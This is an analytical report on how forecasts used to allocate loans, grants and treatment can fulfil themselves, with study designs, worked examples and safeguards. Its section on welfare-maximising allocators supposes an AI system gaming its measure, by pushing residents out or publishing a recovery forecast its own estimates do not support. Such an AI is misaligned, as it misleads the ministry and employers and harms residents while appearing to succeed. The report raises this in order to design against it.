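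Suppose that with radiotherapy, 70 in 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 in 100 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 in 100 of the fast-growing group do. If the two groups are the same size, a new policy of withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse.

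van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC will stay the same or rise whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with good forecasts, provided the treatment harms no group. This is true however accurate the model was beforehand. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

A rising AUC can also mean that treatment is helping, if the hospital previously treated nobody and then began treating patients who were predicted to do well. When a hospital starts giving extra care to high-risk patients, effective care tends to lower the AUC, as with the readmission model in the first section. An auditor therefore has to know what the allocator did before it had the model. The proof covers only a model with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that used to treat everyone alike, so a change in AUC is harder to interpret for a bank that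 already treated applicants differently before it had the model.

### What good calibration shows

In the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated on records from before its introduction and is still calibrated afterwards, then for each group of patients, either the treatment decision did not change or the treatment made no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

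This would reassure an auditor about the switch to the model, but not about the allocation itself. Suppose lenders had refused loans on a street for decades, then adopted a model trained on their records and kept refusing loans there. The model could be calibrated before and after its introduction because the refusals never stopped, and they could still be causing the street's decline. In a model with many inputs, harm to some people can also cancel out benefits to others with the same score. Calibration after introduction alone is even weaker evidence, since the bank in the opening example achieved it by raising its forecast to 15%.

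A calibrated forecast also cannot show whether a resource works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker sees a perfectly calibrated forecast that is better than she expected. The good forecast suggests that treatment helps if similar people received a lot of it in the past, and the opposite if they received little. She wrongly believes they received little, so she withholds a treatment that works.

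### Designs that can measure the effect

To measure a forecast's influence, researchers need to compare cases with the same underlying risk but different forecasts or allocations. The most reliable way to get such cases is to allocate help at random near the cutoff for receiving it. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) describes a design in which the allocator helps the highest-ranked cases, refuses the lowest-ranked and randomises in between. This tie-breaker design was used earlier to decide which new university students to offer remedial English.

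The ministry with the 20% cutoff could go on paying grants to towns with forecasts below 15%, go on refusing those above 25%, and hold a lottery for the rest. Any later difference between winners and losers, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of the grant. The lottery can also show whether the grant's benefit grows or shrinks as the score rises, according to *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018). It would not capture the effect of publishing the forecast, which might frighten residents of funded and unfunded towns alike. (A later section considers keeping a small lottery running permanently as a safeguard.)

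Researchers can instead randomise who sees the score, as Redfin did with its flood scores. This measures how much the forecast changes outcomes by changing decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that ran for 30 months from 2017. Software calculated a risk score for every defendant awaiting trial, but judges saw the scores of only a randomly chosen group. Seeing the score made little difference to judges' decisions overall, and therefore to what defendants did. In an earlier trial of software that recommended programmes for job seekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

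A result of this kind shows that the score is not causing the decline as people currently use it. The result would no longer apply if managers began requiring staff to follow the score. A trial can also mislead if seeing many scores changes how a judge decides the cases shown without one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomising by caregiver, so that some doctors have the model for all their patients and others never have it.

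Before such a trial, an allocator can run the model in "shadow mode", recording its forecasts without acting on them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials kept using their existing process to choose whom to help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. The forecasts could not have influenced that figure, although 12 of the 100 received rental assistance through the existing process.

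If nobody will randomise, researchers can compare cases just above and just below the cutoff for a decision. The studies of Peruvian borrowers and American credit inquiries did this, and the studies of the 1930s maps compared areas on either side of a boundary. The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff or boundary, and it measures the effect only for cases near it. It is also much less precise than randomising, as the Wisconsin study below shows.

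Model updates also provide evidence, because a new version can change forecasts overnight while the people or houses stay the same. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three 2019 updates to the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's automatic estimate of a home's value. A 1% higher Zestimate raised the seller's asking price by 0.73%. For a given asking price, it also raised the final sale price by 0.08%. Zillow then used the new prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones, so its earlier estimates affected its later ones.

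In simulations, the researchers found that errors soon faded, because each of these effects is below 1 and the Zestimate averages over several comparable homes. They also found that local price disturbances at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic disappeared within a few months. This is rare evidence about a complete loop in a working system. But it concerns temporary errors, and a loop that corrects those can still increase the harm from a lasting shock. The method also assumes that buyers' tastes did not change in the same way on the same dates as Zillow's algorithm.

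Simple before-and-after comparisons are even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues note that courts have often introduced risk scores alongside other reforms, so the scores may have contributed little to a fall in the jail population.

### When logged data are enough

An allocator may be able to estimate its forecasts' influence from ordinary records, but only if it has stored the forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* trains a second model to predict outcomes from people's characteristics and the forecasts they received. This is difficult because most models give the same forecast to people with the same characteristics. If everyone with a low income gets a high risk score, the allocator can't tell from the records whether low income or the score caused their defaults.

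The paper identifies three situations in which the records can separate the two:

- The forecasts contain some randomness, so similar people get different scores. To assess a new model this way, the old one must have had some chance of giving each person the score that the new one would give.
- The forecast depends on people's characteristics in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Suppose default risk changes with income in a straight line, but the score also uses the square of income. Any curve in the default rates must then come from the score.
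- The forecast takes only a few values, such as "high" and "low", while risk changes smoothly. A jump in outcomes where the label changes is then due to the label.

Randomness is the safest of the three conditions because the other two also require the score's effect to add to the effect of the person's characteristics. That assumption would fail if a bad score hurt poor applicants more than rich ones. In simulations based on census data, a little random noise in the forecasts was enough. When none of the three conditions held, the second model did worse with the forecasts than without them.

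All three methods assume that one person's forecast does not affect another person's outcome, and that forecasts do not change the characteristics the model uses. Both assumptions are doubtful for neighbouring houses. According to the paper, regulation currently keeps lenders from setting interest rates at random to learn their effect.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the effect. Researchers commonly plan for 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of decline in two equal groups, the standard approximation for the number in each group is

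n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rate without the resource | Rate with it | Towns needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 15% | 10% | about 680 |
| 12% | 10% | about 3,840 |

A ministry could use a lottery among just 118 towns to test the grant in the earlier example, which cut the risk from 30% to 10%. To detect a five-point effect, it would need almost 1,400 towns, all with forecasts near the line. A large bank can easily find that many borrowers, but few countries have that many comparable towns.

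Spillovers make the problem worse. The comparison overstates the grant's benefit if a funded town draws shops and workers from its unfunded neighbour, and understates it if the funded town's recovery helps the neighbour. Researchers can avoid much of this bias by randomising whole regions, but towns in a region tend to rise and fall together, so each adds less information. With ten towns to a region and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the ministry would need 1.9 times as many towns, or about 112 per group instead of 59.

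The results of a small trial may also not hold for a large programme. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health service that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because its few staff could not respond to so many patients in time. Repair grants that work in ten towns could likewise do less well in a thousand if there were too few builders.

Towns also change slowly. Duarte and Fonseca could measure credit defaults within two years, but the gap in house values across the 1930s map boundaries kept growing until about 1980. An allocator could watch early signs such as building permits or refused mortgages, but a substitute chosen for convenience can mislead. Liu and colleagues describe a well-known American case in which a healthcare algorithm seemed equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when researchers measured need by spending. More direct measures of health showed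 large racial disparities, because Black patients with the same needs typically incurred lower costs.

### The Wisconsin early-warning system

Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a model to forecast which pupils will finish high school on time. The state advises schools to help pupils labelled "high risk" first, which should make the forecasts self-defeating. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the model's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

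The model ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the threshold between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

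The study therefore cannot establish whether the forecasts changed anything. A rise of five points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Farina and Perdomo's example of an abrupt response, mentioned earlier, was a jump in graduation rates at one of these lines, so it is less certain than it sounds.

Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cutoff for the main comparison. If the state had drawn lots among the same pupils, and 80% to 85% of them graduated, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points instead of 6.8. Matching that precision without a lottery would have required roughly four times as many pupils.

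If the labels did have little effect, the most likely reason is that the forecasts didn't lead schools to give students more help. Staff in about two-thirds of school districts logged in to see the scores each year, but Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on them. They also describe a federal trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

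The model also underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Successful help prompted by the forecasts would cause an error in this direction, but is unlikely to explain one so large. Among white pupils with a predicted chance of about 35%, around 80% graduated. Help that raised the graduation rate by five percentage points could explain only a small part of that gap, unless it worked far better for pupils well below the line.

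### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor who cannot run a trial can still look for signs of a loop, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How a loop could produce it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes worsen abruptly at the decision line | Losing the resource does the damage | Another programme uses the same line, or staff adjust the inputs to get favoured cases across it |
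| AUC rises after the allocator withdraws from high-risk cases | Withdrawal makes the worst-ranked cases worse | Record-keeping improved, or a recession hit weak places hardest |
| Outcomes change soon after a new model version | People act on the new forecasts | The new version detected a real change early |
| Refused applicants who borrow elsewhere do better than forecast | The forecast included harm from the refusal | The other lender picked the safest of them |
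| One group's results stay poor while others' improve | The group never receives the improved resource | The improvement does not suit that group |

The last sign is easy to miss because the group's own record doesn't change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, treatment with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology improves, doctors may never discover that it could now save some of those patients.

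Auditors should also check who records the outcome. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because a model had predicted it. The forecast would then come true even if the patient's health was no worse than expected. A model's accuracy can also change without any feedback loop if doctors consult it only for difficult cases.

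Some of the innocent explanations are quick to test. If staff are adjusting inputs, unusually many cases will have scores just on the favourable side of the cutoff. To test whether a new model version detected a real change early, an auditor can run the old and new versions on the same past records and look at places where only the new version raised the forecast. If those places were already getting worse before the allocator acted, the new version probably detected a real decline. If they got worse only afterwards, and similar places whose forecasts did not change did not get worse, the allocator's response is the more likely cause.

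## Objectives for an AI system that allocates resources

A trial can show how much a grant helps different kinds of town, but a ministry with too few grants still has to decide which towns get them. If an AI system makes the choice, the ministry has to give it an objective. Suppose three towns want the same grant.

| Town | Risk of decline without the grant | Risk with the grant | Reduction in risk | Expected declines among the three if this town gets the grant |
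|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 1.65 |
| Belford | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 1.40 |
| Corley | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 1.50 |

A system designed to avoid risk, as a lender would, funds Corley. One designed to put need first funds Arden, and one designed to maximize benefit, meaning the improvement the grant causes, funds Belford. If the ministry faced the same choice in 100 regions, it should expect 10 more declines from always funding Corley than from always funding Belford, and 25 more from always funding Arden than from always funding Belford.

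### Allocating by predicted risk

According to Liu and colleagues, most automated decision systems in fields such as healthcare, education and finance rely on risk forecasts. Developers test how well these systems predict, but nobody has to show that the systems improve people's lives.

A system that funds the safest town creates the loop described in earlier sections. Corley has a 10% risk with the grant and Belford has a 60% risk without it, so the next model learns from a gap of 50 points. The gap would be 30 points if neither town had the grant and 20 points if both did. Funding the riskiest town avoids this loop, but a high risk doesn't mean a grant will do much good, and in Arden a grant hardly helps.

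*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that ranking by risk can also magnify differences between groups. In its simulation, two groups of 10,000 people have normally distributed risks, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If the system ranks people perfectly and helps the riskiest half, members of the higher-risk group are about 1.5 times as likely to get help. If it helps only the riskiest 5%, it reaches 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the other, a ratio of 2.8.

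A less accurate ranking narrows the gap. On the same assumptions, scores with a correlation of only 0.2 with true risk would select about 5.5% of one group and 4.5% of the other. Moon and colleagues derive an approximate rule for very scarce resources:

ratio of selection rates ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cutoff score, ρ is the accuracy of the ranking and Δ is the gap between the group averages. Because the three are multiplied together, improving accuracy matters most when the resource is scarcest.

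Whether a disparity in selection rates is harmful depends on what the system allocates. In American breast cancer records, a model that selected the riskiest 5% of patients would choose 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients, because the Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death. If selection brings faster treatment, more help goes to the group in greater need. But by the same arithmetic, a lender that accepts only its safest applicants would exclude most of a group whose average risk is only slightly higher.

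Moon and colleagues suggest grouping people with similar scores into bands and drawing lots within each one. This gives up some precision to spread access more widely. Their evidence for the effect of accuracy comes from adding random noise to existing scores, not from comparing better and worse models in use. The formula would also apply to a ranking by benefit.

### Forecasting the outcome with and without help

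A forecast that a job seeker is "at high risk of long-term unemployment" can mean that she is at high risk whatever the job centre does, or only if it does nothing. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that ordinary forecasts cause problems because of this ambiguity. Strictly, the forecast is her risk if the job centre treats her as it has usually treated similar people. A caseworker who takes it to mean that nothing will help her may give her training place to someone else, which makes the forecast come true.

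They recommend making two forecasts for each town, one with the resource and one without. Arden's risk of decline is 80% without the grant and 75% with it, so the grant would hardly help. In Belford, the grant would halve the risk from 60% to 30%. An ordinary forecast might have given only the 75% for a funded Arden and the 60% for an unfunded Belford, which would be little help in deciding where the grant would do more good.

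People with different values can also use the two figures to settle an argument. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute based on a real case in Austria. "Hawks" want to reserve the best training for job seekers at moderate risk, because they think it is wasted on those at high risk. "Doves" want to help those at highest risk. The hawks would be right about the three towns, because the town with the middle level of risk would benefit most.

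*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) used records of about 100,000 people registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Long-term unemployment affected 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men. Workers at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. A policy of withholding these programmes from high-risk workers would probably have been a mistake, because they would have kept missing training, and the lack of that training had helped put them at high risk.

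The paper estimated each person's prospects with and without training, then simulated both policies. Prioritizing the highest-risk workers narrowed the gap between women and men without raising long-term unemployment overall. Hawks and doves could therefore have agreed on this policy for different reasons.

This is a simulation based on past records, so it relies on those records containing everything that influenced both who got training and who found work. The same pattern may not hold in other countries. Zezulka and Genin cite Sharma and Wilder's study of randomised trials, which found that benefit often does not rise steadily with risk.

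### Two other ways to handle a forecast's influence

A forecaster could instead anticipate the effect of its own forecast and announce a figure that will come true. Zezulka and Genin object that this can make patients worse off. Their example is based on a study of pneumonia in Pittsburgh, in which patients with asthma had a low recorded risk of death because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors took the low risk as a reason to send these patients home, more would die.

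Suppose a group of patients has a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 25% risk at home, and doctors admit half of the patients whose forecast risk is 15%. A forecast of 15% for this group is then exactly right. But if the doctors had seen both figures, they could have admitted everyone and kept the risk at 5%. This is a strong objection to accuracy as the objective, because the forecast was accurate and patients died as a result of it.

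Another approach is to choose the forecast that has the best consequences, even if it is inaccurate. Perdomo has suggested that forecasters might aim to steer outcomes towards socially desirable targets. Insisting on accuracy can seem cold when a forecast can bring about something good.

Zezulka and Genin reply with an invented story about the Austrian city of Graz. Its caseworkers favour job seekers at moderate risk, so modellers who want to help women label more of them "moderate". At first, more women get training. Then the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, stop trusting them and reserve training places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men. As a result, the gap between women and men widens.

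Real caseworkers might not notice, or might approve. The stronger objection is that steering assumes people agree on the goal. If a system only recommends Belford, an official who wants to help Arden can't tell how much risk her choice would add. With both forecasts for each town, she can work out that it would add 25 points, and then decide whether helping Arden is worth it.

It is less clear whether officials would use the figures. In a trial mentioned earlier, caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programmes for job seekers. Liu and colleagues note that the software based its recommendations on estimated benefit. Caseworkers might have responded better to the two forecasts behind each recommendation, but the trial did not test this.

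The proposal also assumes that reporting the two figures does not change them. Zezulka and Genin think this is usually realistic if the decision-makers don't provide the treatment themselves and the figures stay private or are communicated sensitively. It is less realistic for towns, because publishing Arden's figures could persuade employers to leave, which would raise its risk with or without the grant. The risk without the grant also depends on whether other lenders step in, and they may be using the same forecasts. Counterfactual forecasts are therefore likely to work better in a job centre than in a credit market.

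### Why benefit is harder to estimate than risk

As with refused loan applicants, no record shows the same town both with and without the grant. Suppose the ministry has records of 100 towns like Belford and 100 like Corley, none of which received a grant. It can estimate each group's risk with a standard error of about five percentage points, so it will almost never mistake a 60% risk for a 30% risk.

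To estimate benefit from the same number of towns, the system would have to fund half of each group by lottery and compare the halves. The standard error of the estimated benefit would then be roughly nine points for towns like Belford and eight for towns like Corley, while the true benefits differ by only ten points. About one in five such studies would wrongly show a greater benefit for towns like Corley.

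That mistake would do limited harm, since the ministry would fund a town where the grant lowers the risk by 20 points instead of one where it lowers the risk by 30. Errors are most likely when two benefits are close, and that is also when they matter least. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Casacuberta and Hardt that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how benefits vary.

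Allocating by benefit can also create a loop. Suppose the grant would once have cut Arden's risk by 30 points, but after years without funding, the town has closed its school and lost its younger families, and the grant would now cut the risk by only five points. A system that allocates by benefit will pass Arden over again, and another year without money may reduce the benefit further. Each estimate would be correct, as the risk forecasts were in earlier examples.

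### Helping the worst-off

This history is one reason to fund Arden even though the grant does less there, since the ministry may have partly caused the low benefit. Many people also think that those in the greatest danger have the strongest claim to help, even when helping others would do more good in total.

The grant is six times as likely to prevent a decline in Belford as in Arden. To choose Arden based on this year's results alone, the ministry would have to value preventing a decline there more than six times as highly as preventing one in Belford. That weight could be justified if Arden's residents are much poorer. A standard formula in development economics, with the setting that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use, makes a small cash payment worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. The weight is harder to justify if residents of Arden and Belford are equally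 well off now and Arden only has the worse forecast.

The ministry could also judge each option by how the worst-off fare under it. Burgh and Melo (2026) study such objectives in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, including the average welfare of a chosen share of the population, starting with the worst-off. If welfare here means a town's chance of avoiding decline, the three towns start at 20%, 40% and 70%. If the ministry considers only the worst-off town, it funds Arden, which raises the lowest chance to 25%. It funds Belford if it instead averages the two worst-off towns, because that average would be 45%, compared with 32.5% if it funded Arden.

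In data on college attendance, Burgh and Melo found that such objectives moved places towards people with lower welfare, without the planner having to set weights for particular groups. In data from a job-training programme, the allocation did not change. Someone still has to make a value judgement about how much of the population counts as worst-off.

### Accuracy first, survival second

An allocator may have to rely on a forecaster that gives one figure for each recipient, as a rating agency does. Manso argues that such a forecaster should give weight to the borrower's survival as well as to accuracy. He proposes that rated firms pay the agency a small fee. The agency would then lose income when a firm failed, so it would have a reason to prefer the more lenient of two equally accurate rating policies. He accepts that fees can bias ratings, but expects little distortion if the fee is small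 compared with the agency's concern for its reputation.

An AI forecaster could likewise use survival only to choose between equally accurate forecasts. In an earlier example, the true risk to a town would have matched the forecast whether the system forecast 10% or 95%, and a system that minimised its Brier score chose 95%. If accuracy is measured by the gap between the forecast and the true risk, the two forecasts tie at zero and the survival aim favours 10%. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, 95% scores better and the survival aim has no effect.

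In practice, two forecasts will seldom be equally accurate, so designers might add a small reward for survival instead. For the first town in this report, whose honest forecast was 10%, a system that minimises its squared error plus 0.04 times the town's true risk will forecast 6%. The lender will then lend more, and the true risk will be 8%. The town is safer than it would be with an honest forecast, but the lender has relied on a figure two percentage points too low. With a weight of 0.1, the system would forecast no risk at all, and the true risk would be 5%.

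If the same system also allocates the grant, accuracy cannot help it choose among Arden, Belford and Corley, because it can forecast the outcomes correctly whichever town it funds. Its choice then depends entirely on the survival aim and which towns that aim covers. If the aim covers all three towns, the system funds Belford. If it covers only the funded town, the system funds Corley, which has a 90% chance of avoiding decline with the grant.

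Rating agencies already have a financial interest in particular borrowers, because the firms they rate pay them. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. For example, on a 2005 credit line for the Walt Disney Company, a fall from A+ to A would have cost nothing, but a further fall to A− would have raised annual interest by as much as $225,000.

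Rating agencies downgraded firms less often when the downgrade would cost the firm more. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost lowered the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or 26% of the average rate. Agencies also made costly downgrades later. *Do rating agencies cater?* (Kraft, 2015) similarly found that Moody's made more favourable adjustments for borrowers with contracts tied to their credit ratings.

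Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' reluctance to downgrade was greater for potentially more profitable clients, which suggests a commercial motive rather than the concern about harmful spirals that Manso would want. The reluctance also appeared at every rating level, whereas a concern for firms' access to credit should have been strongest just above the investment-grade line. The median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year, which seems too little to endanger most firms large enough to have such loans.

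The ratings also became less accurate. Among firms with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after the two biggest agencies reached large settlements over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. So Manso's condition, that the fee should matter much less than reputation, may be hard to meet. The company behind an AI forecaster would face the same temptation if it earned fees from the borrowers it scored.

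### When survival is the wrong aim

Even an unbiased concern for firms' survival can do harm, because some firms should fail. Suppose a failing firm can borrow $100 million for a project that has a one-in-five chance of returning $400 million and otherwise returns nothing. The project loses $20 million on average, but the owners still have a reason to try it, because they have nothing left to lose and would keep whatever remained after repaying the lenders if it succeeded. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

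*Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) models a rating agency that earns more from high ratings but incurs a penalty when a highly rated firm fails. The agency gives high ratings to many firms, though not to those about to default. Investors know the ratings are inflated but still learn something from them, so they lend more cheaply to highly rated firms. Some weak firms that would otherwise have closed gamble the money on risky projects. Somewhat stronger firms switch from risky projects to safer ones, because cheaper debt leaves their owners with more to lose.

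The overall effect can be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad when the gamble has a large possible payoff. Manso's model leaves out this danger because it takes the firm's earnings as given.

In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023) tested a simplified version in a laboratory. Participants played the investors, and a computer made the firms' decisions. When investors could see ratings, more firms chose the safer project and fewer chose the risky one, mainly because a good rating made each investor expect the others to invest. This shows that inflated ratings can help, but not how often they help in real markets, because the researchers set the payoffs.

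Saving one firm can also affect others. Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Exorbitant Privilege?* that risky firms just above the investment-grade line borrowed unusually cheaply, apparently because their ratings were inflated. These firms gained market share by buying other companies and cutting their markups. A forecaster whose only objective is the rated firm's survival would ignore any harm to its competitors.

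### Maximising total welfare

A system that maximises total welfare would count everyone its policy affects, including those competitors. It would also count the harm that a self-fulfilling forecast causes, instead of treating the forecast as a success. If every town has equal weight and the grant has no other effects, this system funds Belford. If the ministry counts people instead of towns, and Corley has 60,000 residents while Belford has 30,000, the system funds Corley. That spares an average of 12,000 people from living in a declining town, compared with 9,000 if it funds Belford.

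A seemingly technical choice of measure can change the whole policy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, using a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. Each payment cost $100, and it cost $13 to find out how poor a household was through a short survey. They considered a programme with survey data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%.

When they measured welfare by the number of poor households reached, this programme already had the right balance between surveys and payments. When they used the formula that gives more weight to poorer households, the programme should have spent more on surveys and paid fewer people. Both measures favour the poor, and an official could easily have chosen either one without expecting the choice to matter.

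They also treat the size of the programme as part of the decision. With the three towns, funding Belford instead of Corley prevents 0.1 more declines on average, but a second grant would let the ministry fund both and prevent another 0.2. The ministry might therefore do better to pay for another grant than for better forecasts. In German employment records, most of the gain from prediction came from information about people's past dealings with the employment agency, and further data added comparatively little.

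The allocation also depends on how many years of effects the system counts. Over one year, a grant lowers Arden's risk by five points. If ten years of grants would rebuild the school and bring families back, counting effects over the whole decade might favour Arden over Belford. But the ministry would have little evidence about effects so far ahead, and the system could justify almost any choice by assuming large enough future benefits.

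Zezulka and Genin object to letting modellers settle questions about a system's objectives, because modellers are not elected. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say their method needs a planner with well-specified goals. Officials can change their minds about a goal after seeing what they would have to give up to pursue it, so they need forecasts made without assuming that goal.

A system that maximises a measure of welfare may also raise the measure without helping anyone. If the measure is Belford's unemployment rate, the system could lower it by encouraging unemployed residents to move away. If the system also publishes the forecasts, it could predict a recovery that its own estimates don't support, to persuade employers to stay. This might work for a while, but it would be the same steering as in Graz, and employers would have good reason to ignore the next forecast.

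Separating the jobs would remove some of these opportunities. One system could forecast outcomes with and without a grant, and be evaluated only on the accuracy of its forecasts. The ministry would choose the measure of welfare and the period it covers. A second system would allocate the grants but could not alter the forecasts or the measure. It could still favour grants that push poor residents out of town. To prevent that from counting as success, the ministry could measure the welfare of everyone who lived in Belford when the policy began, including those who leave.

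## Limits and safeguards on the allocator

An allocator with a good objective can still act on a wrong forecast. Limits restrict how far or how fast it can shift the resource in response to a forecast, whatever its objective. The earlier example of the ministry's grant is useful for comparing these limits. The town's risk of serious decline is 10% with the grant and 30% without it. The ministry pays only if the forecast is below 20%, so a forecast of either 10% or 30% would prove accurate.

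### Gradual and slower cuts

The ministry could replace its trigger with a taper, which reduces the grant steadily as the forecast risk rises. Suppose the town's risk rises by two points for each tenth of the grant it loses.

| Full grant up to a forecast of | No grant from | Feedback strength in between | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 2 | 10%, 20% (unstable) and 30% |
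| 10% | 30% | 1 | Every forecast from 10% to 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 10% only |

The feedback strength is the benefit of the full grant, 20 points, divided by the width of the taper. The bad outcome disappears only if this strength is below 1, which requires a taper wider than 20 points. Under the first taper, a town with a forecast of 22% would still end up at 30%, even though the taper looks gentler than a trigger. Under the second, any forecast between 10% and 30% would prove exactly right, so the forecaster would never discover a mistake.

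The widest taper is expensive, because the ministry pays part of the grant to towns with forecasts of up to 50%. It also reduces the grant after small, lasting shocks that would not set off a trigger. If a factory closure permanently adds five points to the town's risk, the risk settles at 15% under the trigger, which leaves the full grant in place, and at 20% under the widest taper, which cuts the grant by a quarter.

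The ministry could instead keep the trigger but cut the grant by no more than a tenth of its full value each year. This doesn't change either fixed point, but it gives the forecaster time to correct an error. Suppose the first forecast is 21% when the true risk is 10%. The first cut raises the true risk to 12%. If the forecaster measures that correctly, the forecast falls below the trigger and the ministry restores the full grant. Without the limit, the town would have lost its whole grant after the first forecast.

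An accurate forecast after any of the first four cuts would allow the town to recover. The fifth cut raises the risk to 20%, and from then on even accurate forecasts lead to further cuts. Four years is long enough to learn whether borrowers repay, but may be too short to learn whether a town is declining. Limits on the speed of changes are especially useful for AI systems, because a new version of a model can change thousands of decisions at once. These limits should apply only to cuts, since restoring resources slowly would prolong the harm.

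### A guaranteed minimum

With a floor, the ministry always pays at least a fixed share of the grant. If the floor is half, the town's risk is 20%. The ministry pays in full only below 20%, so the town stays on half funding and the forecast of 20% looks correct. The floor lowers the bad fixed point from 30% to 20% but does not remove it.

If the floor is 60%, the risk is 18%. The next accurate forecast falls below the line, full funding returns and the risk drops to 10%. The ministry pays the reduced grant only until the forecaster catches up. In general, the floor has to be larger than

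(risk without the grant − funding line) / (risk without the grant − risk with it)

which here is (30 − 20) / (30 − 10), or one half.

A floor of 60% leaves a town's true risk at 18%, only two points below the 20% threshold. If forecasts have a standard error of four points, about three in ten towns at that risk will still get a forecast of 20% or more. A floor of 80% lowers the true risk to 14% and cuts that share to about 7%.

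The formula assumes that every part of the grant does equal good. If the first half pays for teachers and removes 15 of the 20 points, a floor of half the grant is plenty. If the grant pays for a sea wall that is useless until it is finished, 60% of the money may achieve nothing.

A floor also stops a temporary shock from having permanent effects. In an earlier example, a bad year added 11 points to the town's risk, and the town never regained its grant. With a 60% floor, the risk would be 29% during the bad year and 18% afterwards, so the grant would return. But a floor can't rescue the town that has lost its school and its younger families, because its risk is 25% even with the full grant.

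If an AI system allocates the money, the funding floor should be a rule that the system cannot change. If the floor is just one term in the system's objective, the system can sacrifice it to improve another term.

### Duties to serve and random exceptions

A duty to serve obliges an allocator to accept everyone who meets published conditions. This stops a forecast from causing a refusal, but the forecast can still raise the price. A bank that has to lend, for example, can charge a rate that pushes the borrower into default. If regulators also fix the price, the allocator can avoid the duty only by leaving the market.

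Suppose an insurer covers 90 safe homes with expected claims of $1,000 a year each, and 10 dangerous ones with expected claims of $6,000 each. The average across all 100 is $1,500, but regulators hold the price at $1,200. If the insurer can drop the dangerous homes, it makes $18,000 a year. If it has to keep them, it loses $30,000 a year. It then has good reason to leave the market altogether, and the safe homes would lose their cover too.

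The ministry could also make random exceptions by giving the full grant to 5% of the towns that its rule refuses, chosen by lottery. This would hardly move the response curve, since the average risk among all the towns the rule refuses would fall only from 30% to 29%. But the records would now include towns that had a forecast of 30%, received the grant and declined only 10% of the time. The ministry would learn from them that its refusals were causing most of the declines it predicted.

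Exceptions would also help the lender that never corrected its 14% estimate because it refused the whole group. It could lend to 50 of those 1,000 applicants each year and expect four defaults if their true risk is 8%, or seven if it is 14%. It would need several years of such loans to tell the two rates apart, and would risk three extra defaults a year to get that information. The lender has to choose the applicants by lottery, because loan officers would tend to pick the most promising ones.

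### Backstops

An outside backstop supplies the resource when the usual allocator withdraws. A backstop that replaces 60% of a lost grant changes the town's response curve in the same way as a 60% floor, but the money comes from someone other than the allocator.

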